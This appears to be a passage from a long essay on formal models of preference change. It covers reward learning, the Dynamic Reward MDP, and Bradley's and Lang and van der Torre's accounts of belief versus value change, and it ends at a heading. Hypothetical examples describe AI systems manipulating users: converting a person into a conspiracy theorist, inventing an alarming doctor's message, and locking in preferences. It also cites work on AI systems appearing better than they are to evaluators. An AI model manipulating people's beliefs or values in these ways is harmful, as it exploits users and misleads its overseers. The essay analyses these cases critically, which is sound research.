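# Separating value change, belief change and self-knowledge in formal models of people

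## Reward functions and the changeable reward parameter

A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists use a similar function, the utility function, to describe what a consumer wants. AI researchers use reward functions to set a machine's goal, which is often to do what some person wants. In most of these models the function never changes. But people change, and the machine may cause part of the change. For example, a video recommender that someone uses every day for years will probably affect what she likes to watch. Some models therefore let the reward function vary over time and put everything that can vary into one variable, the reward parameter, written θ (theta). The same change in θ can correspond to quite different changes in a person.

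### Markov decision processes and expected utility

The standard model of a machine that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts, ⟨S, A, T, R⟩. For example, an MDP could describe a household software assistant that plans dinners for a woman named Nora. S is the set of states, here the possible contents of Nora's fridge. A is the set of actions, here proposing fish or proposing lentils. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ when the assistant takes action a in state s. After a fish dinner, for instance, the shop might restock the fish by the next evening with probability 0.7. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for the step, perhaps 6 for a fish dinner and 5 for lentils.

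A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The assistant has to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over some number of steps H, called the horizon (seven, for a week of dinners). The model assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, which *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and the textbooks call the Markov property. If last month's dinners matter for tonight's, the modeller has to include them in the state.

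The 6 for fish can itself be an average. Suppose Nora gives good fish a utility of 10 and bad fish a utility of −30, and thinks that one fish in ten is bad. The expected utility of an option is the sum of each possible result's utility times its probability, so fish gets 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6. Lentils give 5 for certain, so she prefers fish. Then she hears that the fishmonger's cold store broke down, and she raises the chance of bad fish to one in five. The expected utility of fish falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, and she now prefers lentils. Her utilities for good fish, bad fish and lentils have not changed.

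### Learning a reward function from choices

The assistant can't look up Nora's numbers in a file. Reward learning means inferring a reward function from what people do, such as their choices, ratings, corrections or clicks. The data often consist of pairs. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, each data point holds two partial histories and a choice between them, and the learner uses a choice model to infer a reward function from the choices.

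The choice model carries most of the assumptions. The usual one goes by the names Boltzmann rationality and Bradley–Terry model, and it gives the probability that a person picks A over B as

P(A over B) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. So people choose better options more often, and they rarely go wrong when the gap is large. With β = 1 and rewards of 6 and 5, Nora picks fish about 73% of the time; with a gap of 3 points she would pick the better dinner about 95% of the time. Reward learning runs the formula backwards, from the choices to the gap. It recovers only the gap, since rewards of 106 and 105 would produce the same choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point, and traces the formula back to the logit models that economists took up in the 1970s. Other choice models are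 possible. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) analyses three, one of which has people compare the total reward in two stretches of behaviour and another the regret in them, meaning how far each falls short of the best behaviour.

Reward-learning methods also generally assume that the chooser has full information. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that people lack it when they give feedback, and that their biases and passing moods also affect the learned reward function. A learner may infer from people's clicks that they prefer clickbait, or from a weak chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose. In Nora's kitchen, suppose a learner has data showing that she chooses lentils 95% of the time, but no information about the cold store. If it keeps the reward for lentils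 at 5, it has to cut the reward for fish from 6 to 2, exactly as if she had come to like fish less.

### The Dynamic Reward MDP

The paper by Carroll and colleagues is also the origin of the model with a changeable reward parameter that most concerns us here, the Dynamic Reward MDP or DR-MDP. The five authors, all at UC Berkeley, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They define a DR-MDP as a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩ in which

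- S is a set of states;
- Θ is a set of reward parameterizations, the values that θ can take;
- A is a set of actions;
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is a transition function for the state and the reward parameter together;
- {R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)} is a family of reward functions, one for each θ in Θ.

This model extends the ordinary MDP in two ways. First, a single transition function updates both the state and the reward parameter θ. When the assistant serves fish, the step that empties the fridge may also change Nora's θ, and that change may depend on the state of the fridge and her previous θ. Second, the model has a family of reward functions, one for each θ, so the same dinner can be worth 6 under one θ and 2 under another. An ordinary MDP is the special case with a single θ.

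Carroll and colleagues call θ the person's "cognitive state" and let it contain anything about her that affects how she evaluates a step, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. In a definition they label informal, her reward function under her present θ is the output of a state-of-the-art reward-learning technique used to learn how she would currently evaluate any step.

Carroll and colleagues define what somebody wants in this strange way because they doubt that a person has one "true" reward function, and doubt even more that anyone could identify it if she did. The drawback is that θ depends partly on the person and partly on the technique. If a future technique could separate hunger from taste, getting hungry would no longer count as a change in reward, even though people would get hungry just as before. Carroll and colleagues accept this and let the choice of technique determine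 what counts as reward change, though they think a change of belief about the world generally should not count. For their analysis, they take Θ and its dynamics as given.

### Which θ judges each step

"Maximise the sum of rewards" is a complete instruction in an ordinary MDP, but not in a DR-MDP, where each step has a reward for every value of θ. The modeller also has to choose whether to evaluate each step as the person would at that step, at the start, or at the end.

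The paper's main example concerns Bob and an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. In his natural cognitive state, Bob assigns a reward of 10 to the system doing nothing and −100 to it showing him conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and he then assigns −100 to the system doing nothing and 100 to it showing him more. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state. No policy is best under the reward functions of both states, and Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP of this kind normatively ambiguous.

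Three objectives show how much depends on the choice of θ. Real-time reward uses θₜ, the parameter at each step, so the system maximises the expected value of Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). Initial reward uses θ₀, the parameter at the start, for every step. Final reward uses θ_H, the parameter after the last step, for the whole history. The sums below assume that Bob starts in his natural state and that the horizon is three steps.

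| Objective | θ that judges step t | System always does nothing | System always shows conspiracies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | θₜ | 30 | 100 |
| Initial reward | θ₀ | 30 | −300 |
| Final reward | θ_H | 30 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, the first exposure loses 100 points, and the converted Bob then gains 200. With only two steps, conversion would not be worthwhile, because it would total 0 points, compared with 20 without it. Final reward favours conversion even with a single step, because it gives no weight to Bob's original objection.

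Optimizing initial reward can drive a person away from θ₀, even though the objective looks safe because it uses only θ₀ and ignores any later change in the person. It can also prevent good changes. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system maximizes this objective by keeping him one, and by converting him back if he recovers by chance. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Another counterexample, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose great ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. Under initial reward, the assistant pushes him into poetry and holds him there, although his later reward function values that life at −10 per step.

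Existing systems already reflect such choices, mostly without anyone having made them deliberately. Carroll and colleagues match recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of reward) to the real-time objective, because a click reflects the user's preferences when she clicks. Learning a reward model from a user and then training a chatbot against it for long conversations is close to the initial reward objective. The usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare finished answers after reading them, resembles the final reward objective. These matches are loose because they rest on several idealising assumptions, such as that the state reveals θ and that everyone's θ changes by the same rules. The people who rate a chatbot's answers are also often not the people who later talk to it.

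Making θ part of the state turns the DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP with a longer state (s, θ) and a single reward function, but Carroll and colleagues argue that this doesn't help decide which θ should determine the reward. If the reward at each step comes from the current θ, the modeller has chosen the real-time objective without arguing for it. Otherwise, the formalism leaves open which θ to use. They do prove that once someone has fixed an objective, every DR-MDP can be reduced to an ordinary MDP by storing the full history in the state and giving the objective's total as reward at the end. The proof doesn't show which objective to choose. They compare eight objectives and find that each one either leads to influence that the person may well not want or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many settings.

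### What came after the 2024 paper

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a machine ethics workshop paper, is a direct successor to the DR-MDP, which it lists among its keywords. It treats alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want, as steering how preferences develop over time. It also splits the single reward parameter to some extent, by distinguishing four layers of preference: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values.

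Other models still commonly use a fixed reward parameter. Much of the relevant work is on assistance games, in which a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows. The game in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters, but one is drawn at random at the start and stays the same throughout. *PB-GRPO* (2026) trains a dialogue agent on simulated users played by the language model Claude Sonnet 4. Each user's hidden preference stays the same through a conversation of up to eight rounds, so the agent can discover it but not change it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's θ differ from round to round, but the entire sequence is fixed before play begins. It can therefore represent a person who changes, but not the assistant's influence on that change, which is why the DR-MDP has a joint transition function.

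Kanwal and Tran's four layers separate kinds of wanting, from a passing urge to a lifelong commitment. None of them covers beliefs about the world, so we cannot use them to identify what happened when Nora moved from fish to lentils. Her move could be the result of any of three kinds of change. Value change is a change in what a person cares about for its own sake while her information stays the same, as when Nora comes to object to the killing of fish. Belief change is a change in the probabilities she gives to states of the world outside her, as when Nora hears about the cold store. A change in self-estimate is a change in what she believes about her own values and tastes, as when Nora eats lentils for a month and finds out that she had liked them better all along.

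## Three changes that look the same in one reward parameter

A restaurant rating can depend on all three at once: what Nora cares about, what she believes about the kitchen and what she thinks she enjoys. Suppose she asks a software assistant about a place she has never tried, and rates the idea of eating there as

rating = w · E[h] + k

where w is her weight on health, h is +1 if the food is healthy and −1 if it isn't, and k is her estimate of how much she enjoys the cuisine. E[h] is the expected value of h. If she thinks the food is healthy with probability p, then E[h] equals p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The weight w is one of her values and p is a belief about the world. The estimate k is part of what she believes about herself, so it can be wrong, for instance because she has only ever eaten the cuisine at an airport.

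At first w is 8, p is 0.25 and k is 3. That makes E[h] −0.5 and the rating −1, so she prefers to stay at home, which she rates at 0. After she interacts with the assistant, her rating is +1, and she goes. Three histories could explain the change.

| History | w | P(healthy) | E[h] | k | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 8 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 3 | −4 + 3 = −1 |
| The assistant talks her into caring less about health | 4 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 3 | −2 + 3 = +1 |
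| The assistant tells her that the kitchen fries less than it used to | 8 | 0.375 | −0.25 | 3 | −2 + 3 = +1 |
| The assistant sends her to a tasting, and she likes the food more than she expected | 8 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 5 | −4 + 5 = +1 |

Hearing about the frying doesn't change how much she cares about health, and she still thinks the food is probably unhealthy. The tasting changes neither her weight on health nor her opinion of the kitchen. It may not change her enjoyment of the cuisine either, only her estimate of that enjoyment. A combination of changes can also produce the same rating. If w falls to 6 and k rises to 4, the rating is again +1, because one rating gives only one equation in three unknowns.

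In a DR-MDP of this example, the assistant can recommend the restaurant or not. A reward learner that uses Nora's ratings gives the recommendation a reward of −1 before the change and +1 after it. In every history, the parameter θ moves from the value for −1 to the value for +1. If the assistant's own reward is her rating, the assistant gains the same 2 points from each change, so its best policy is to bring about whichever change is easiest.

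The measure of influence doesn't distinguish the three histories either. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences the reward if θ evolves differently under it than under an inaction policy, where the AI does nothing. Suppose Nora's rating would have stayed at −1 without the assistant. Then all three histories count equally as influence, even though the assistant told her news about frying in one and persuaded her to care half as much about health in another.

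The definition of a DR-MDP doesn't force this merger. Θ can be any set, so a modeller could store the triple (w, p, k) as θ, and the histories would then end at three different values. But the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare use θ only to look up rewards or to check whether its path differs from the path under inaction, and none of them treats one component of θ differently from another. A learner of the kind they describe wouldn't output the triple anyway, since it outputs only how Nora evaluates each step. With more restaurants in the model, the learner's outputs would start to differ between histories, because a lower w improves her rating of every place she suspects of unhealthy cooking, while news about one kitchen affects one rating. Her ratings would also differ between histories if she found out for certain whether the food was healthy.

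The same compression happens when developers train language models on human feedback, since a reward model turns a whole text into one number. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the true decision also depends on things outside the problem specification, such as a shift in someone's preferences as she labels many examples in a row. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead models a person who acts while receiving rewards from a reward function she doesn't know. For example, a recommender might suggest films to a user who is still learning which ones she likes. When her choices change, she may simply know her reward function better. Nora's tasting is a similar case, which a DR-MDP would store as a new θ.

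### Why belief change stays inside θ

Carroll and colleagues know that θ mixes these changes, and in an appendix call it strange to model a mere change of belief as a change of reward function. They are less sure about a person who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want the assistant to serve another. They still don't distinguish these changes in their formalism, partly because separating them is hard and partly because any separation requires a normative stance.

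To keep beliefs out of the learned reward, a technique would need either a correct model of how people's feedback departs from what they want, or feedback that doesn't depart from it. Carroll and colleagues call the usual Boltzmann model of people clearly wrong, and they cite earlier proofs that learning human biases from behaviour is impossible in general. Undistorted feedback would have to come from something like the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, which must be omniscient.

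There is some evidence from real people that the problem is as bad as this suggests. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, and the analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6–20% of the time, and more often on the harder pairs. About half of the participants also tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out which facts mattered to them, and the researchers could not tell which from the choices. Beliefs about the patients were unlikely to change much, since the repeated pairs came with the same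 eight facts every time, and nobody was trying to influence the participants. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't provide enough information, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

Nora's w, p and k are hard to estimate, but they are different things even if nobody can recover them from her ratings. Carroll and colleagues take Θ and its dynamics as given, so they could have taken her beliefs as given too. The best reply on their behalf is probably that developers will train systems on learned rewards, which mix beliefs with values, so an analysis that started from values already separated from beliefs would describe systems that nobody can build. This is a good reply if the aim is to predict what trained systems will do, but a weaker one if the aim is to decide what they ought to do.

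A model can also partly separate out beliefs. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), which Carroll and colleagues cite on this point, the AI system sees the full state of the world but the person sees only some observations. From these she forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each sequence of states that could have produced what she saw. She prefers whichever option has the higher expected total reward under that belief. Her feedback can be badly wrong even if her reward function stays fixed, because the system can look better than it is. To correct for her beliefs, a learner has to know how she forms them. The paper also includes an example in which no model of the person leads to good results from training on such feedback.

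Even if someone solved the estimation problem and p had its own variable, the designer would still need the normative stance to decide whose probabilities to use when scoring an outcome. Carroll and colleagues think one would want an objective that doesn't let the AI gain by making the person's beliefs worse. They suggest, as one possibility, scoring each step as she would score it if her beliefs were correct. If the restaurant's food is unhealthy, the correct E[h] is −1. Nora's rating with w = 8 and k = 3 is then −5 whether she believes 0.25 or 0.375, so the assistant gains nothing by reassuring her.

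That rule seems sensible for frying, where somebody can inspect the kitchen. It is harder to apply to religious or political beliefs, because the designer has to say which are correct. It also overrides Nora's opinion about her own dinner, and she might object even if her opinion is wrong. Kanwal and Tran's formal model gives belief its own variable alongside the layered preferences, but someone still has to set limits on how much inner conflict or later regret a system may cause.

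But leaving everything in θ is also a normative choice. If each step is evaluated by θₜ, a belief that the assistant planted yesterday has the same authority as a value that Nora has held for twenty years. Carroll and colleagues can be agnostic about what to call reward change, but any objective they define over θ will treat the two alike. The normative reason therefore shows that separate variables don't remove the need for a judgement, but it doesn't support merging them.

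### Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues also tell a story about Diana that is mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energized, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she is energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, though she knows she will object at the time.

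| Reward | Bob | Diana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | In his natural state, the system does nothing | Tired, the trainer does nothing |
| −100 | In his natural state, the system shows him conspiracy theories | Tired, the trainer nudges her |
| −100 | Converted, the system does nothing | Energized, the trainer does nothing |
| 100 | Converted, the system shows him more | Energized, the trainer nudges her |

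The transitions match too.

Under real-time reward, converting Bob lost to inaction over two steps and won over three. The general sum shows why. Over H steps, inaction collects 10H, while constant conspiracy theories collect −100 once and 100 at every later step, which makes

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

This is more than 10H when 90H > 200, or H is above roughly 2.2. Since H is a whole number of steps, converting Bob gives the higher total from H = 3 on. At ten steps, the total is 800 with converting and 100 without.

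No mixture of the two does better. If the system waits a step before the first exposure, it swaps a step worth 100 for one worth 10. If it stops after converting Bob, it loses 200 at that step, because converted Bob gives inaction −100 where he would have given more conspiracy theories 100. From H = 3 on, then, the best policy starts at once and never stops. (A table in the paper's appendix lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, which contradicts both the main text and the sums above.)

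Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic models in which θ has two values and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average reward per step achievable after the change exceeds the best average without it by some margin, then maximising real-time reward favours influence when the horizon is long enough. The theorem does not cover Bob, because he returns to his natural state when the system stops, but his case depends on the same comparison, 100 per step against 10.

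Not everyone will accept these sums, because they add ratings from two different Bobs. One might say that if conversion is so bad, natural Bob should rate the first exposure lower as the horizon grows. With 100 steps to go, he would have to rate it below −8,900 to make inaction the better policy. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and the two would keep changing their ratings in response to each other forever.

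Another problem is that reward learning recovers only the differences between rewards. If we subtract 150 from both of converted Bob's rewards, inaction gets −250 and more conspiracy theories get −50. He would choose as before, but converting him would no longer be optimal at any horizon. The three-step result therefore depends on measuring the two Bobs' rewards on a common scale, which no amount of data on their choices can establish. Carroll and colleagues try to stay agnostic about whether such comparisons make sense.

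### What the four numbers leave out

The same results hold for Diana. Under real-time reward, the trainer should nudge her whenever there are at least three steps, and under initial reward, it should leave her on the couch if she starts there. Yet many people will want different answers for Bob and Diana. For the sake of argument, Carroll and colleagues suppose that natural Bob is the right judge in his case and energized Diana in hers. An objective that uses only the states, actions, transitions and rewards will then be wrong for one of them, because those inputs are identical in both cases and so it must recommend the same behaviour. They conclude that even where a uniquely correct behaviour exists, the structure of the DR-MDP may not be enough to identify it.

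The comparison between Bob and Diana works only if the right answers for them differ. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that they do, since nudging Diana against her present wishes may be paternalistic. In their rough marking of the examples, they give converting Bob a cross and nudging Diana a question mark. A reader who would leave both alone won't learn anything from this pair.

The conclusion also allows a designer to write a different objective for each case. A designer who knows that one setting is about conspiracy theories and the other about exercise can privilege a different θ in each, and Carroll and colleagues agree that this is easy for toy examples. They worry about open-ended systems such as social media feeds, where any choice of content influences the user a little, perhaps towards a hobby or a political party, and nobody can write a separate objective for each possible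 influence.

One way to test how much of the difference between the stories is just information that θ left out is to change a fact and keep the rewards the same. Suppose the theory that Bob sees is true, so the local water company did hide a contamination, and the system shows him the court documents. His rewards could still be 10, −100, −100 and 100, but the system now seems to be informing him. Or suppose that the trainer gets Diana off the couch by inventing an alarming message from her doctor. Her rewards could also stay the same, but the trainer now seems to be manipulating her rather than encouraging her. In both variants, the judgment depends on whether a belief is true, and a model that kept beliefs separate and compared them with the facts could represent this difference.

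I think most of the original contrast is of this kind, at least in Bob's case, because a conspiracy theorist is defined mainly by beliefs about the world.

Diana's change is harder to classify. She learns nothing about the world, but her energy rises, and she may also rediscover that she enjoys working out, which would be a change in self-estimate. Carroll and colleagues themselves say her change may not be a true preference change.

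θ also leaves out how the change came about. Diana presumably signed up for a personal trainer, whereas Bob, in his natural state, wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories. A DR-MDP has no direct way to express an objection to being changed in a certain manner, because its rewards evaluate steps, not moves from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues list this among its limitations. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that some value changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. A system that tracks only θ can't follow this rule, since a legitimate change and an illegitimate one can end at the same θ.

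Carroll and colleagues concede that their result relies partly on incomplete specification, and that one could blame the model for omitting the information that would distinguish the cases. They reply that designers will never in practice elicit and represent everything relevant, so similar rewards will turn up in settings that call for opposite treatment. This is plausible, but their examples overstate how easily it happens. Each has one external state, two actions and four numbers that they chose. A richer model might include that Diana is sleeping better after a month and that Bob has lost some friends, which would make their rewards less likely to coincide.

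Even so, separate variables would not settle every such pair of cases. Imagine two men who both care mostly about their careers. One has an assistant that keeps arranging afternoons with his children, until he cares more about them than about his job. The other's assistant keeps arranging evenings with a video game, until he cares more about the game. Suppose neither man learns anything new about the world or his own tastes, and their weights shift by the same amount. A model with separate values, beliefs and self-estimates would represent the two changes in the same way. Anyone who approves of only one of them needs a view about which values are worth acquiring, or which ways of acquiring them are acceptable.

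## Belief change: new information, same values

The two career men came to care about new things without learning anything. In a belief-induced preference change, by contrast, new information changes how a person ranks her options while her values stay the same.

We can say exactly what stays fixed by distinguishing two kinds of preference. A fundamental preference ranks complete outcomes, which are descriptions that specify everything the person cares about. A derived preference ranks options whose outcomes are uncertain, so it also depends on how likely she thinks each outcome is. Hearing about the cold store changed Nora's derived preferences but not her fundamental ones.

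### Old sushi, rain and mustard

Lang and van der Torre's *From Belief Change to Preference Change* (2008) begins with a diner who wants to eat the sushi on his plate until he learns that the cook used old fish. A complete outcome is defined by whether he eats and whether the fish is fresh. He ranks eating fresh sushi first, not eating second, whether or not the fish is fresh, and eating old sushi last. The news doesn't change this ranking, but he now thinks eating fresh sushi is very unlikely.

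His preference for eating over not eating is derived. Lang and van der Torre suggest that he compares the most plausible outcome in which he eats with the most plausible outcome in which he doesn't. Before the news, the fish he would eat was most plausibly fresh, and afterwards it is most plausibly old.

Whether his preferences count as having changed depends partly on which variables the modeller includes. If the model has a variable for eating but none for freshness, it treats "he eats" as a complete outcome, and his fundamental preference appears to reverse. A reward learner without information about the fishmonger's cold store makes this mistake about Nora.

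Lang and van der Torre classify preference changes by what changes and by what triggers it:

| Example | Trigger | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The diner learns that the fish is old | News about a world that was already that way | His beliefs |
| Someone wants a walk until it starts to rain | An event in the world | The world, and his beliefs about it |
| Someone tires of mustard A and starts to like mustard B | A development in the person | His tastes |
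| "Let's take a trip!" | A command or suggestion | His ranking of outcomes, directly |

Fundamental preferences stay the same in the sushi and rain examples, but some other cases are harder to classify. Alice is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality, until she wins ten million dollars in a lottery and puts quality first. Whether this is a change in the world or in her tastes depends on whether the modeller counts Alice as part of the world.

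In their formal model, a person has one ordering of outcomes by plausibility and another by preference, and news revises only the plausibility ordering. They then ask which principles hold for the preferences derived from these orderings. For instance, the principle that only surprising news can change these preferences holds under some of the rules they consider, but not under others. It can fail for a pessimist who plans to stay at home and expects a dry day, but thinks that it would rain if he went out. He would most like to be out in dry weather, then at home in dry weather, then out in the rain, so he prefers to stay at home. He then learns from a reliable forecast that the day will be dry whatever he does. He already expected a dry day, but now he prefers to go out. An observer who concluded that his values had changed, because the news was unsurprising, would be wrong.

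### Bradley's account, with numbers

A plausibility ordering can't express that the fish is probably fresh but that the risk is too high. The philosopher Richard Bradley gives an account with degrees. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, starts from the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, in which a person has a probability p and a desirability v for every proposition, including propositions about her own actions. Let the Aᵢ be a set of states of which exactly one holds, such as "the fish is fresh" and "the fish is old". The desirability of a proposition X is then an average over the ways in which X can be true, weighted by their probabilities:

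v(X) = Σ v(X and Aᵢ) · p(Aᵢ | X)

In this theory, the desirability of X measures how good it would be for a person to learn that X is true. If she is already sure of X, it isn't news to her, so she is neutral about it.

The next step is a rule for changing probabilities. People often become less sure of something without becoming certain that it is false. Suppose the diner smells something slightly off, and his probability that the fish is fresh falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Jeffrey's rule gives the new probability q of any other proposition B:

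q(B) = Σ p(B | Aᵢ) · q(Aᵢ)

If he thinks fresh sushi would make him ill with probability 0.02 and old sushi with probability 0.5, his overall probability of illness from eating it rises from 0.068 to 0.212. The rule is correct when the probabilities conditional on each state (here 0.02 and 0.5) stay the same, a condition Bradley calls rigidity.

Bradley then requires the same of preferences. If the diner preferred to eat, supposing the fish is fresh, before he noticed the smell, he should still prefer to eat on that supposition afterwards. The same goes for every other pair of options and every state. Bradley's reason is that our comparison of options on the supposition that a state holds should not depend on how likely we think that state is. He proves that, given the usual axioms and some technical assumptions, a person whose conditional preferences are rigid in this sense revises her attitudes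 by a rule he calls generalised conditioning.

But rigidity doesn't rule out every change of values. Suppose the diner starts to mind that the restaurant serves old fish to anyone, and so takes 8 points off every outcome in which the fish is old, whether he eats or not. His preferences supposing the fish is fresh don't change, and neither do his preferences supposing it is old. Yet he now cares about something new, and reporting the restaurant will appeal to him more. Bradley therefore also requires that, when a change comes purely from belief, the states keep their desirability relative to one another. If a lecturer would much rather teach advanced decision theory than introductory logic, hearing what the head of department intends shouldn't change how much he would rather teach it.

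Together these conditions give the new desirability w of every proposition:

w(X) = Σ v(X and Aᵢ) · q(Aᵢ | X) − k

The number k is the same for every X. Bradley describes it as the amount by which the world has turned out better than the person believed (or worse, if k is negative). Subtracting k keeps the desirability of a certainty constant.

In the table below, the diner initially values eating fresh sushi at 10, eating old sushi at −20 and not eating at 0. He is equally likely to eat or not whether the sushi is fresh or old, which keeps the arithmetic simple. In the last column, he instead smells nothing but loses his taste for raw fish, so he values eating fresh sushi no more than not eating.

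| | Before | After the smell | After going off raw fish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the fish is fresh | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Eats, fresh | 10 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| Eats, old | −20 | −15.5 | −15.5 |
| Doesn't eat | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Eats (average) | 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

After the smell, k is −4.5, so every complete outcome gains 4.5 points. Desirability is relative to expectation, and the diner now expects less. The gaps between complete outcomes are the same as before. Eating fresh sushi still beats not eating by 10, and not eating still beats eating old sushi by 20. Only the average for eating has fallen relative to these outcomes. In the last column, eating and not eating are as desirable as in the column before, but the gap of 10 between eating fresh sushi and not eating has disappeared. Someone who saw only how he rates eating and not eating couldn't tell which history was his.

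The test also depends on which states the modeller uses. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, cites a later result of Bradley's that, for any two states of mind, a modeller can divide up the possibilities so that generalised conditioning leads from one to the other. For example, if the modeller makes "he eats fresh sushi" a state of its own, even losing his taste for raw fish satisfies rigidity. So rigidity distinguishes belief change from value change only if the modeller names the states in advance, as facts about the world outside the person, and also checks that the gaps between them are constant.

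In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), Bradley sorts models by what they allow to vary. Classical conditioning changes only the person's information. Jeffrey conditioning also changes her prior beliefs, and generalised conditioning changes her fundamental desires too. Becker's thesis, named after the economist Gary Becker, is that fixed and universal tastes are enough to explain behaviour.

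### How news reaches a preference

News can change what a person expects an option to lead to. In Bradley's example, he learns that red wine, but not white, reduces the risk of a heart attack, and he may then prefer red. News can also change the probability of a state that the option doesn't affect. If he plans to take his children to the park when he gets off work early, a forecast of dry weather makes getting off early more attractive, though no more likely. The sushi example is of this second kind, because eating the sushi doesn't affect whether it is old.

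A single piece of news can do both, and the effects can cancel. Bradley imagines that some friends invite him to the seaside. He declines because they will probably go sailing, and he would rather stay at home than sail. Then he hears on the radio that no boats are launching. The trip now looks attractive, since he could have his friends' company without sailing. But his friends love sailing and have probably heard the news as well, so they may not go, and being there alone is the outcome he would like least. He still stays at home. His beliefs have changed a good deal while his values have stayed the same, and an observer sees the same choice as before.

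The account covers only the rational effect of what somebody learns. Bradley points out that a person who learns about the effects of heavy drinking by drinking, or about a snake in the house by standing on it, may change in ways that the information doesn't explain. The same can happen when an assistant warns the diner about old fish with vivid pictures of food poisoning. If he is still disgusted by sushi that he knows is fresh, the warning has changed his conditional preferences as well as informing him.

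### Grüne-Yanoff's objections

Grüne-Yanoff compares Bradley's model with Sven Ove Hansson's, which is in the AGM tradition, named after the logicians Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Hansson represents a person's preferences as a set of pairwise comparisons. When one comparison changes, he looks for the consistent set that differs least from the old one.

Take someone who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After trying some menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan food, so she has to give up at least one of her other preferences to stay consistent. She could rank the restaurants

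- Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan;
- Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi; or
- Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan.

The last ranking reverses all three of her original comparisons, while each of the others reverses only two. Grüne-Yanoff argues that she shouldn't give up preferences without a reason, because revising them takes effort, they store the results of past reasoning, and her plans and identity depend on them. Hansson's model therefore excludes the last ranking. Bradley's model only requires her to assign new desirabilities to the restaurants and gives no reason to choose one ranking over another.

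Grüne-Yanoff uses cases like this to make four criticisms of Bradley's model. It is unrealistic because it starts with new desirabilities for a whole set of options, whereas people often start with one reversed comparison. For the same reason, it leaves out how one reversal spreads to other preferences. It also ignores relevant information, such as how similar the new ranking is to the old one and which comparisons the person never made. Finally, adding a measure of similarity to the model can make its advice misleading. One measure he tries adds up differences in desirability, and all three restaurant rankings come out equally close to the original. Another counts how many options get a new desirability. With four options, moving the favourite to the bottom then counts as a minimal change, though it reverses three comparisons.

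These are fair points about changes of taste, but Grüne-Yanoff explicitly restricts his comparison to preference changes that beliefs don't drive. The sushi diner starts with a new probability rather than a reversed comparison, and Bradley's formula determines everything else, up to the choice of scale. The requirement to keep all the gaps between states is also a form of conservatism. *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* reports a related result, that for a person with precise probabilities, and under suitable conditions, requirements of minimal change on preferences lead to Bayesian conditioning.

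The charge of unrealism is harder to answer, since few people have a probability and a desirability for every proposition. Bradley (2009), in *Revising incomplete attitudes*, represents an undecided person by a set of probability and desirability functions instead of a single pair. Grüne-Yanoff replies that this still can't describe someone who prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C, because every function in the set ranks A above C. I doubt this limitation matters much for belief change, but it matters more if we want to know which preferences a person has actually formed, rather than which ones consistency commits her to.

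Grüne-Yanoff also concedes that the AGM model lacks information about degrees of belief and desire. This is a serious gap for belief-induced change. With the values above, the diner eats the sushi if he thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to be fresh and otherwise leaves it, but a set of pairwise comparisons doesn't contain that threshold.

### Learning rewards from someone who sees only part

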